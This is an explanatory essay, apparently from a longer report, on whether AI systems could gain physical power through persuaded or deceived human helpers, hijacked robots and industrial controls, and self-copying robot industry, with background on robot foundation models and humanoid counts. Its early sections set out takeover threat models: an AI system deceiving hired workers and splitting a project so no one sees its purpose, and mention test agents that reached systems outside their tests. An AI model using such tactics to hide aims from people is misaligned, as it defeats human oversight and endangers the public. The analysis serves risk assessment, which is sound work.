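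The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The fourth experiment used real money. Each participant talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

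Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller commitment than renting a warehouse for an AI system under one's own name, and the donors risked neither their jobs nor prison. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI systems' effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable lasting effect on donations. These results make a one-off favour soon after a conversation plausible, but they are weak evidence about loyalty over months. An AI system could keep talking to its recruits, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

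Average effects may also be the wrong thing to measure. A political campaign has to persuade large numbers of people, but an AI system looking for helpers could talk to a million people and keep the hundred who responded most strongly. An experiment on typical participants can't show what those hundred would be willing to do.

A person who is deceived into helping doesn't have to believe in a cause. He may simply think he is photographing a building for an insurance company. The persuasion experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing false statements in this kind of conversation. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). RentAHuman's workers see a job's description but not its purpose, and they can't reliably tell from the labels whether a person or a program is hiring.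 Deception works only while the helper believes the story, and a long or strange project gives people more chances to see through it.

### What hired hands do not give

A beer delivery is easy to check. A photograph can prove that someone put up a sign, but not that a technician tightened a seal correctly or kept a sample cold overnight. In YeckehZaare's audit, 37% of tasks asked for a photo, 27% for a video and 11% for evidence of the worker's location. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists authenticating workers' evidence without invasive surveillance as a problem that still needs research.

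Skilled teams are harder to hire than individuals. The tacit knowledge in Lee's chip factories is an extreme case, but even a small laboratory needs people who know its equipment and can work together. Instructions from an AI system might make unskilled workers more productive, but they can't include knowledge the system lacks.

An AI system would probably do better to hire an established company, because a contract manufacturer already has trained workers, managers and inspectors. But the manufacturer also keeps records and may want to know who its customer is. A company that makes pumps might ask few questions, while one that handles dangerous materials has legal reasons to ask many more.

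Secrecy is also difficult because workers talk to their families and keep messages and payment records. If the purpose of the work becomes clear, some will quit and some may call the police. Others will carry on. One employer on RentAHuman wanted somebody to impersonate a job candidate, and a related posting from the same source drew 72 applications. But people willing to commit petty fraud might well refuse to help with an attack that could kill their own families.

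The usual reply is that an AI system could split the work so that no worker sees the whole. One person could rent a room, another could receive a parcel and a third could connect a machine. Mehta and Deshkumar found a simple case in which workers did not need to know the purpose of their work. A program had posted seven jobs asking workers to phone an organisation and report the answers in a set format, apparently so that the program could read them without human review. The survey of AI agents acknowledges that splitting work this way could defeat simple checks, and recommends that job filters check combinations of harmless-looking steps.

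A much larger example is Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where tens of thousands of people worked during the Second World War, most of them unaware that they were helping to make material for an atomic bomb. Splitting up the work can therefore hide the purpose of even an enormous industrial project from most of its workers. But the US government ran Oak Ridge openly as a secret military site, with guards, a legal right to punish people who talked, and scientists and officers who knew the purpose and could correct mistakes. Even so, Soviet intelligence had sources inside the bomb project. An AI system working through strangers would have none of the government's advantages, although it could do the work of the informed managers itself.

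Splitting up the work also makes mistakes more damaging. Suppose a project needs all 50 of its tasks done properly, and hired workers do each one properly 95% of the time. The project's chance of success is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The AI system could hire two people for every task. If their mistakes were independent and the system could always tell which result was good, the chance of success would rise to about 88%. If it couldn't tell, the second worker would help much less.

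More workers also mean more people who might report something suspicious. If, for illustration, each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is about 39% with 50 workers and 63% with 100. Adding workers to make a project more reliable therefore makes it harder to keep secret. This conflict is mild for a project that needs five ordinary errands but severe for one that needs a factory. Good checking would ease it because the AI system could then repeat only the tasks that had failed.

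The direct evidence covers only small tasks. Agents have bought deliveries, photographs and phone calls. Neither study of RentAHuman recorded strangers completing a long, technical project whose purpose was hidden from them, and Mehta and Deshkumar describe chains of several hired workers only as scenarios, not as events they observed. Such a project may still be possible. RentAHuman is a young site with clumsy agents and a reputation for scams, so its failures are better evidence about hiring in early 2026 than about what a much more capable system could arrange.

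### Vehicles, robots and industrial controls

Machines, unlike people, don't get suspicious or talk to the police. An AI system can use them only if someone has given it control or it has broken in. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had reached systems and people outside the tests.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, consider what might follow if attackers took over robots on a large scale. By robots they mean self-driving vehicles and drones as well as machines in homes and businesses. They warn that millions of these may be one software update away from serving an adversary equipped with AI. Their threat table sorts the possible effects by who is responsible:

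| Who is responsible | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General war by people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
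| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

The table's rows all describe human attackers, but in the text Vermeer and colleagues list both hostile states and an AGI that has escaped control as possible causes of the worst attacks. Their hypothetical example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of US container shipping. The table describes what each kind of attacker might do with hijacked robots, but it gives no probabilities and doesn't estimate how easily anyone could hijack them.

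Makers of many connected machines can change how those machines behave by sending them new software, so an attacker who controlled the updates could reach a whole fleet at once, much faster than recruiting people one by one. But an update can't change a machine's body. A hijacked delivery drone still can't open a door, and Vermeer and colleagues themselves remark that a hacked Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. The worst cases in their paper require robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry enough computing power to run an AGI. Those robots don't yet exist in large numbers, and according to the paper, experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

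For this reason, Vermeer and colleagues worry less about specialised machines and would like manufacturers to favour them. A household robot that can only vacuum, for example, is mainly a threat to privacy. Vehicles are an important exception. A self-driving car has only one job, but it is heavy and fast, so it can kill people or block a road even without hands. Drones are lighter, but a large one can still do serious damage if it crashes into a crowd.

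One update wouldn't reach every machine, because different makers use different software. An attacker would have to break into several companies or find a flaw that many products share, and the RAND paper doesn't measure how common such flaws are. A manufacturer can send updates without breaking into anything. This is why Vermeer and colleagues are concerned about Chinese suppliers, which include many of the leading makers of humanoid robots.

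Hijacked machines would also be hard to keep control of. Cars and drones run out of power, and people can block them, disconnect them or stop repairing them. An attacker might use a fleet for a few hours and then lose it. A few hours could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but lasting control would require people or other machines to keep the fleet running.

Industrial controls are less visible than robots and may matter more. These are the computers that open valves, run pumps and switch electricity in factories, power grids and waterworks. Vermeer and colleagues point out that engineers often connected these systems to networks long after designing them, whereas robot makers can still build in security from the start. An AI system that got into a plant's controls could operate large, powerful machinery, but only in ways the equipment allows.

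Human attackers have already done damage through existing machines. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine by operating the grid companies' own control systems. Trained crews restored the power within hours, largely by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. Vermeer and colleagues fear that such crews may be scarce after a future attack if robots have taken over much of the repair work by then.

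## Whether robots lack bodies, skill or training data

A robot replacing one of those repair crews would have to enter a substation it had never seen, find the right switch and throw it without breaking it. Robots are still poor at jobs like this, and roboticists disagree about why. Some blame the body, especially the hands. Others think existing bodies could already do much useful work and that control is the weak part, either because the learning methods are immature or because nobody has recorded enough training examples.

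### How a robot foundation model works

Many companies now train robot foundation models instead of programming each movement in advance. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from varied robot, video and language data to control robots across many tasks. A well-documented example is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the model.

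To train a robot model, developers first record teleoperated robots doing chores. Each recording includes camera images, motor commands and the positions of the robot's joints. Earlier models learned mostly from good demonstrations. The model π0.7 also learned from clumsy ones, from recordings of older models running robots without human control (including their failures), from first-person videos of people doing tasks, and from images and text on the web. Other developers add practice in simulation.

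Next, the developers take a vision-language model, which has learned from web data how pictures relate to words. It can recognise a fridge and describe how people open one, but it can't move a robot's arm. Physical Intelligence started with a version of Google's Gemma 3 that has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It then attached a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the "action expert", which takes the larger network's internal signals as input and turns them into motor commands.

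Both networks then train on the recordings. At each moment of a recording, the model receives the recent camera images and joint positions and has to predict what the robot did next. In simplified form, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise:

average of log π_θ(next actions | recent observations, context)

Here π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the actions in the recording, and the average is over the whole dataset. "Context" means the instruction and any other information that comes with the recording. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is severe when the model assigns a tiny probability to something the robot did.

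Recordings that show different ways of doing the same task cause a problem at this stage. Suppose half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right. A model that learned the average of the two would drive the arm straight into the cup. Flow matching is part of the solution. With this technique, the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. Different starting numbers can lead to different movements, so the model can send the arm left or right without averaging the two paths.

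A model trained with flow matching alone could copy bad work as readily as good work. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the points where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is put to work, its operators ask for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. This lets the model learn from thousands of poor attempts without imitating them.

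A typical order might be "clean the kitchen". One part of the system breaks this into steps such as "open the fridge door". A second part, an image generator, draws what the cameras should see once the step is done, because words alone don't specify how the gripper should hold the handle. The action expert then produces a short series of motor commands. The robot usually carries out only the beginning of the series before the model takes in new camera images and predicts a new series.

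Developers can then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of its own attempts. *π\*0.6* (2025), a paper on an earlier Physical Intelligence model, describes a method called Recap. It trains a second network to estimate, from the current situation, how well an attempt is likely to turn out. Recap labels an action good if it leaves the robot better placed than the network predicted, and bad otherwise. The robot model trains on both kinds of action, with their labels, and when the robot is in use, operators prompt the model for good actions only. People can also take over when the robot is going wrong, and their corrections are added to the training data.

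### What robots could do in 2026

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's report on its own model, compares the model with specialist models, each trained with Recap for one job. π0.7 succeeded about as often as the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and was sometimes faster. This is good evidence that one model can have several difficult skills, but weaker evidence that it can acquire a new one, because π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of those specialists at work.

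A T-shirt test went further from the training data. The company had many recordings of a small robot folding shirts, but none of its UR5e system doing so. That system has two heavy industrial arms, each with a simple parallel-jaw gripper, so π0.7 had to find a different way of moving. It folded the shirts successfully 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Human operators with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience did about as well on their first attempts with the same arms.

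Physical Intelligence told a robot running its π0.7 model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which was a new task for it. The robot made several false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several of these sessions, the company used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that writes the steps, and the robot could then work without the coach. When the company searched its training data for the source of this ability, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in somebody's home and some related material in a public dataset.

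In an early air-fryer experiment, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, one of them says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. A low score may therefore partly reflect how badly people explained the job. If a strong language model could learn to write the better explanation itself, general AI progress could reach robots quickly.

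Results from paying customers are rarer. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) covers two trials of π0.6. A robot in a commercial laundry worked autonomously 92% of the time, and another in a warehouse packed 165 items an hour. According to Physical Intelligence, people watched over the warehouse robots and stepped in when the model made mistakes, and their corrections became new training data.

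The 92% is a share of time, not a success rate. If the other 8% all required a person, an eight-hour shift would include about 38 minutes of human help. One person could in theory look after a dozen such robots, provided no two needed help at the same time. That would save a lot of labour, but the laundry would still need someone who could do the job.

Long jobs are harder because the robot has to remember what it has already done. A memory system that Physical Intelligence announced in March 2026 allows complex tasks of more than ten minutes. Another of the company's methods improves precise movements with only a few hours of practice data. Nearly all of these results come from the company that sells the models, and nobody else has repeated the tests under the same conditions. Figure also reported its own 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, which gives some idea of how much performance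 can drop outside a prepared setting.

Anthropic tested whether a general AI model with no special training in robotics could operate a robot that someone else had built. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first round, in which eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude finished its tasks in about half the time the other team took. Claude couldn't do the work alone, and got stuck on connecting to the robot.

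Less than a year later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming itself in three separate trials described in *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). A person plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The four tasks that both human teams had completed took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 an average of less than ten minutes. Opus 4.7 connected to the camera and the laser distance sensor, wrote a program to steer the robot, and detected the ball.

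The model still didn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the push well enough to get it there. People with a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push at once. Ilie and colleagues say that none of their tasks tested direct control of the robot's legs, so the experiment measured how fast an AI system can learn to use a finished machine. The rapid improvement is relevant to whether an AI system could use equipment already on the market, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one could make a clumsy robot skilful.

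### The 100,000-year data gap

Many roboticists think more recordings would give robots the skill they lack. The largest robot dataset contains one year of recordings, while a large AI model is trained on 100,000 years of material. Goldberg calls this difference the "data gap". People collected the robot dataset in under a year, and Goldberg remarks that at the same rate, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set would be ready in 100,000 years.

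The wait depends on how many robots record at once. A hundred thousand robots recording around the clock would close the gap in a year. If people had to operate them, they would need to work about 876 million hours, which would take some 438,000 full-time operators working 2,000 hours each that year. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, their labor would cost about $17.5 billion, and the robots would cost extra. The largest technology companies could afford this if they were sure it would work. The million hours of housework that the Chinese company had recorded by 2026 are about 0.1% of the 876 million hours needed.

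Varied training data is harder to get than many hours of similar data. Data from hundreds of thousands of people folding the same towel would teach a robot very little about working in a substation. Goldberg notes that factories already have robots working around the clock, but these mostly repeat the same weld or spray the same panel, and their owners save little of the data.

It is also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of data. A robot model inherits much of what its vision-language model learned from the web, which may be why two recordings of air fryers helped as much as they did. But text contains almost nothing about how hard to squeeze a wet glass. The amount of text used to train a good chatbot is a reasonable first guess at how much data robots need, but nobody has a theoretical reason to expect the two amounts to be similar.

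Online video is the most obvious source of more training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, stacking or folding. But he says software can't recover precise 3D finger movements from flat images, and he doesn't expect researchers to solve this in the foreseeable future. π0.7 avoids part of the problem. Its image generator, trained on web images and video, only has to draw what the scene should look like after the next step, not how each finger moves. Robots can therefore learn a good deal about what to do from video, but they still need data from real robots to learn how to do it.

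In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the complexity of physical environments. Their company's business depends on collecting real data, and Sequoia is one of its investors, but Goldberg reaches the same conclusion from the physics of contact.

The remaining option, which Goldberg proposes, is for robots to collect data while they earn money. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. Over four years they handled more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, far more than the largest research dataset. A few times an hour, a machine drops a package and a person helps. Waymo's taxis collect data similarly, and remote staff guide them through unfamiliar situations. The data improves the machines, which attracts more customers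 and so produces more data. Physical Intelligence is trying to start a similar cycle, and in October 2026 it began letting outside developers upload their own data, adapt its models and run them on their own robots.

Such a cycle could close the gap quite quickly if the fleet were large. Suppose 20,000 robots each recorded 2,000 useful hours in the first year, or about 4,600 years of data in total, and the fleet doubled every year. The fleet would collect more than 100,000 years of data in less than five years. But it would be difficult to get 20,000 robots into varied paid work, because customers won't pay for a robot until it is useful, and a general-purpose robot may need the data to become useful.

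Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and relying on conventional engineering where learning is still weak. At both Waymo and Ambi, engineers combine learned models with separate programs for tasks such as path planning, which they can test and fix one at a time. Hausman and Springenberg prefer a single model that turns camera images directly into motor commands. Goldberg expects that approach to prevail eventually, so he disagrees with its supporters mainly about timing. The Robot Report lists Elon Musk and Nvidia chief Jensen Huang among those who believe such models will give humanoids the skill to do surgery or factory work within a few years.

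### Hands, touch and repair

Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't really have sensors that could capture the signals behind human dexterity, as Clara Collier summarizes him in her interview with Cotra and Lee. Video doesn't record touch, and neither does an ordinary teleoperation rig. If Brooks is right, part of the data gap is a problem with robots' bodies, and recording more hours with the same equipment would still miss the most important signals.

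Collier also gives the usual reply, which comes from self-driving cars. A car's camera is worse than a human eye, but the car makes up for this with lidar and radar, which measure distance using light and radio waves. A robot hand might similarly combine a pressure sensor with an infrared one. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. Drivers need to know distances, and lidar measures them better than eyes do, but nobody has yet shown a similar substitute for feeling a screw start to cross-thread.

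π0.7 provides some evidence on how far a robot can get without touch. The observations that Ai and colleagues describe consist of camera images and joint positions, with no sense of touch at all, and the model still peels vegetables and makes espresso. Its successes show that touch matters less for ordinary kitchen and laundry work than one might expect from watching people do it. Cloth and cardboard are forgiving, though. Connecting a fibre-optic cable or fitting a seal leaves much less room for error.

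Cotra and Binder think good control is scarcer than good bodies. Binder's examples of people doing skilled work through remote manipulators suggest testing this by having a person operate the robot remotely. If the person can do a job that the AI can't, the body is good enough and the control is inadequate. If the person fails too, better AI might not help much.

The 2026 results differ on whether the robot's body was the limit. In Project Fetch, people using a handheld controller got the robot dog to nudge the ball back and Claude's program couldn't, so the dog's body was capable of the task. In the shirt-folding test, experienced operators did no better than π0.7. Some of the failures probably came from the heavy arms and imprecise grippers, which limited both the operators and the model. But the operators were new to those arms and would have improved with practice, so the test doesn't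 establish the best that the hardware could do.

It also matters whether a good robot hand is too expensive or has yet to be invented. Cotra asks whether someone could build an excellent one today for $100 million. If so, the price could fall as manufacturers gain experience, as it did for solar panels. If not, someone has to invent it first. She would like to see a graph of how robot hands have improved over time, next to one of humanoid robot production. Lee suspects that the human body may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match. He points out that aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

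Cotra's broader reason for optimism is the history of software. Programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess separately. Later, training on a very wide range of text produced coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with specialised machines first and general-purpose robots later. Robots are harder to generalise than language models in one respect, because text is the same on every computer but arms differ between robots. The shirt-folding result weakens this objection somewhat, since π0.7 transferred a skill from one body to a much larger and heavier one.

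Even a robot with good hands and good control could be a bad purchase, as Lee's example of Starship's delivery robots suggests. A buyer also needs to know how long an elbow motor will last and what a new one will cost, which success rates and packing speeds don't measure. Binder's calculation of how soon a robot pays for itself also depends on the motor's lifespan and replacement cost.

Lee's point about Waymo's last 1% of cases also applies to the warehouse robot. At 165 items an hour, a robot that handled 99% of items correctly would fail about once every 36 minutes, while one that handled 99.99% correctly would fail about once every 60 hours. A single worker could look after a large hall of the more reliable robots but only a few of the less reliable ones.

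Self-driving cars are an imperfect guide to other robots, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, while a dropped parcel usually just has to go back on the belt. Warehouses can therefore start using robots that are less reliable than any taxi company could accept. Most of the work that keeps a power grid or a chip factory running has less room for mistakes than warehouse work but more than driving.

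### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Cotra wants to project the growth of the robot population, which requires counting it, but the available counts differ widely. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives the first figure from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main statistical body. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives a figure from the consultancy Omdia, and Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, gives one from the research firm Interact Analysis. For the first half of 2026, WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports an estimate from Smart Analytics Global, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports one from Counterpoint Research. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*,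 reports a Chinese industry group's figure.

| Who counted | Period | Humanoid robots | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | About 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional service use |
| Omdia | 2025 | About 13,000 (worked out from the leader's 39% share) | Shipments |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | Over 20,000 | Production |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | Shipments |
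| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Shipments |
| Chinese industry group | First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 | Shipments from China only |

Some of the difference comes from definitions. The IFR requires a humanoid to look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, but doesn't require legs. It leaves out consumer and military robots and counts medical ones separately. If a family bought a humanoid as a novelty, Interact Analysis would count it as production, but the IFR wouldn't count it as a sale.

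A robot can also leave the factory long before it counts as sold. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but recorded sales of 5,215 because some customers had not yet formally accepted theirs. These gaps are too small to explain why one total is three times another. Omdia put Unitree's shipments that year at only 4,200, about a quarter below the figure in the company's filing, so the analysts seem to be estimating rather than counting.

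The Chinese group's figure of 40,000 is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint roughly agree on shipments by the two leaders, Agibot and Unitree, and both leave about 5,000 robots for all other makers. For 40,000 to be right under the same definition, those other makers would have had to ship more than 23,000. The group hasn't published its method, so for now a figure of around 20,000 for the first half of 2026 has better support.

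Shipments are growing fast by any of these counts. Smart Analytics Global estimates that they nearly quadrupled in a year, from 5,100 to 19,100, which is faster than the annual doubling that Cotra and Lee discussed. The firm expects about 60,000 shipments for the whole of 2026 and half a million in 2030. Bank of America's analysts expect 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030.

According to *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026), only about 10% of the humanoid robots made in 2025, or roughly 2,000, went into real applications. Most of the others went to research, data collection and entertainment. Wang adds that most of the real applications were small trials, and that government subsidies, strategic investments and partnerships with suppliers drove most of them. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, likewise says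 that many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models, and that carmakers were testing anywhere from single humanoids to a few dozen per plant.

Linda Sui of Smart Analytics Global gives a more encouraging figure, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Customers may be moving on from research. But "commercial" is a broad term. The Chinese maker UBTECH, for example, has orders for robots for use in car factories and warehouses, and in centres where robots perform tasks to generate training data. A robot in such a centre has a paying customer but doesn't make or move goods that anyone needs. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and data collection only over the next five years.

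Humanoid prices also have a long way to fall. UBTECH's accounts show that it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and took in about 820 million yuan from them and related services, or roughly 760,000 yuan (more than $100,000) per robot. Smaller and simpler humanoids cost much less, but UBTECH's are among those that have handled and assembled parts on trial production lines.

Conventional robots remain far more numerous than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up from 542,000 in 2024, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). That is about 85 for every humanoid the IFR counted. Around 5 million industrial robots are now in operation. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

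These machines already have much of the durability that Lee finds missing in humanoids, but most of them cannot cope with anything unexpected. If Cotra and Binder are right about control, better AI could make many of the existing arms more useful without waiting for factories to build humanoids. The shirt-folding UR5e is an early example, though an arm bolted to the floor would still need someone to bring it the shirts.

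## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

If engineers solve the problems with robot hands, control and repair so that machines can do every job in a factory, industry could build copies of itself without human workers. People would have plenty of time to notice trouble and respond if it doubled every twenty years, but at one doubling a year it would be about a thousand times larger after a decade.

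### Forethought's three stages

Forethought expects growth in three stages: human workers under AI direction, then factories run entirely by robots, then very small machines. It multiplies three guesses to estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI advice might make the average worker twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better planning might triple a firm's output, since top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Former office workers might double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10. In a forum version of its note, it suggests that this increase could happen within a few years.

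Tenfold is probably too high. The first two factors overlap, since the best firms are good partly because they hire the best workers. Binder uses a narrower measure, output from the same inputs, by which a plant better than 90% of its industry produces only about 50% more than the average plant. He thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between good plants and bad ones, because the rest reflects things like location and pricing. Machines also limit output. A well-advised crew can keep a steel furnace running more of the time but can't get ten times as much steel out of it. Most of a tenfold increase would have to come from new plants, which take time to build.

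In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Only the whole network of factories and robots could copy itself, because one factory would make motors and another would make the machine tools that cut the motor shafts. Forethought expects early robots to specialise in making more robots, because no other work would be as valuable. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour, the note estimates a doubling time of about a year, although its appendix ends with the looser figure of "a few years".

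The third stage relies on small things reproducing faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours. Forethought bases its speed limit on animals with brains, which can react to their surroundings. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. But rats eat food that other organisms have made, while an automated industry would have to build its own power supply. The comparison shows that physics allows fast copying, but it is very weak evidence that engineers could design tiny machines that copy themselves and also build everything else an economy needs.

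### A check from factory accounts

For the second stage, Forethought compares what US factories produce with what they own. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value, meaning their sales minus the materials and services they bought, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, but Binder's total for all private equipment and structures in the country, from the same government bureau, is about $27 trillion. The note's summary table also has the fraction upside down.)

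At that pace, manufacturers would need 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years to produce as much as they own. If they put each new machine to work at once, their capital would compound at a rate of 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and double in about 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

Economists call an economy like this an AK model:

output = A × K, so growth rate = sA − δ

K is the stock of capital, A is the yearly output from each dollar of it, s is the share of output reinvested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The calculation above uses A = 0.48, s = 1 and δ = 0. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. In today's economy, A falls as capital accumulates because there are too few people to use the extra machines. If machines can do the work, A can stay constant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits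 to Explosive Growth* is sceptical of forecasts of explosive growth and identifies the AK model as the basis of several of them.

Historical evidence supports the idea that the fixed supply of workers holds growth back. According to a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, growth sped up over the past 10,000 years because extra output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. Late in the 19th century, rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. Robots would restore the link between output and labour, because extra output could be used to build more of them.

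The factory check is still very rough. Manufacturers mostly make goods like cars, food and medicine rather than machines for more factories, and they depend on mines, railways and power stations that have their own capital. Forethought adjusts its figure for labour costs, round-the-clock operation and better management to get a year or less, but the adjustments are guesses.

### Binder's model

Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) replaces this single ratio with a model of the whole economy. He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other, and adds data on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. He then calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

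The calculation starts from the fact that everything an economy produces has to go somewhere:

x = Ax + B(dx/dt) + Dx + c + e

- x is a list of the yearly output of every industry, in dollars.
- A is a table of ingredients. Its entry for steel and cars is the value of steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. (This A is a whole table, unlike the single number in the AK model.)
- B is a table of equipment. It gives the value of each kind of capital good that an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year.
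- dx/dt is how fast output is growing, so B(dx/dt) is the new equipment that growth requires.
- D is a table of wear, the equipment each industry has to replace every year per dollar of output.
- c is what households consume, and e is exports.

Watkins's *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis* explains the equipment term. An economy with output X needs capital K = BX, so producing ΔX more requires BΔX of extra capital.

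To find the fastest growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate, g. Then dx/dt equals gx, and the equation becomes:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. The left side is what remains after the economy has replaced its used-up ingredients and worn-out machines, and the right side is the equipment it needs for growth. Kogelschatz's *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption* gives the same equation without the separate term for wear. When every industry depends on every other, at least indirectly, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate works with all outputs positive. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

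These rates compound continuously. A rate of 0.85 means output more than doubles in a year, since e^0.85 is about 2.3. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

### An economy with two industries

An invented economy with two industries, materials and machines, is small enough to solve by hand.

| Needed per dollar of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
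| Machines owned | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines worn out each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Suppose the machine industry produces $100 of machines a year and uses $40 of materials to make them. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to produce $50 of materials, keeping $10 and selling $40.

To do this, the materials industry needs $100 of machines and the machine industry needs another $100, for a total of $200. A tenth of these machines, worth $20, wears out each year. That leaves $80 of new machines to add to a stock of $200, so the economy grows at 80 / 200 = 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

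Small changes to the example show what drives the result:

- If worse ores meant that the materials industry needed twice as many machines, the stock would be $300 and $30 would wear out. Growth would be 70 / 300 = 0.23, and doubling would take three years.
- If every machine ran for twice as many hours, $100 of machines would do the work of $200. If wear depended only on age, growth would rise to 90 / 100 = 0.9, and doubling would take about nine months.
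- If people took $40 of the new machines for their own use, growth would halve to 0.2.

Running hours matter just as much in Binder's full model. With free labour, the growth rate is 0.61 if plants run as they do now, 0.85 if they run at "emergency" level (day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance), and 1.38 if they never stop. Binder thinks robot factories would fall between the last two.

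### What the robots cost

Robots and computers cost money, so Binder adds two more industries to supply them. He uses the same $30,000 robot as in his shorter article. It would do about $260,000 of work a year and so pay for itself in six weeks.

A robot may earn the price of another robot in six weeks, but the number of robots wouldn't necessarily double that fast, because somebody still has to build the factory that makes them, along with the steelworks and power station that supply it. In a similar calculation by Forethought, a $100,000 robot producing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots in that time would mean building new factories in weeks, so Forethought first raised its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. It then cut the estimate to about a year because AI would also make the robots cheaper to design and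 manage.

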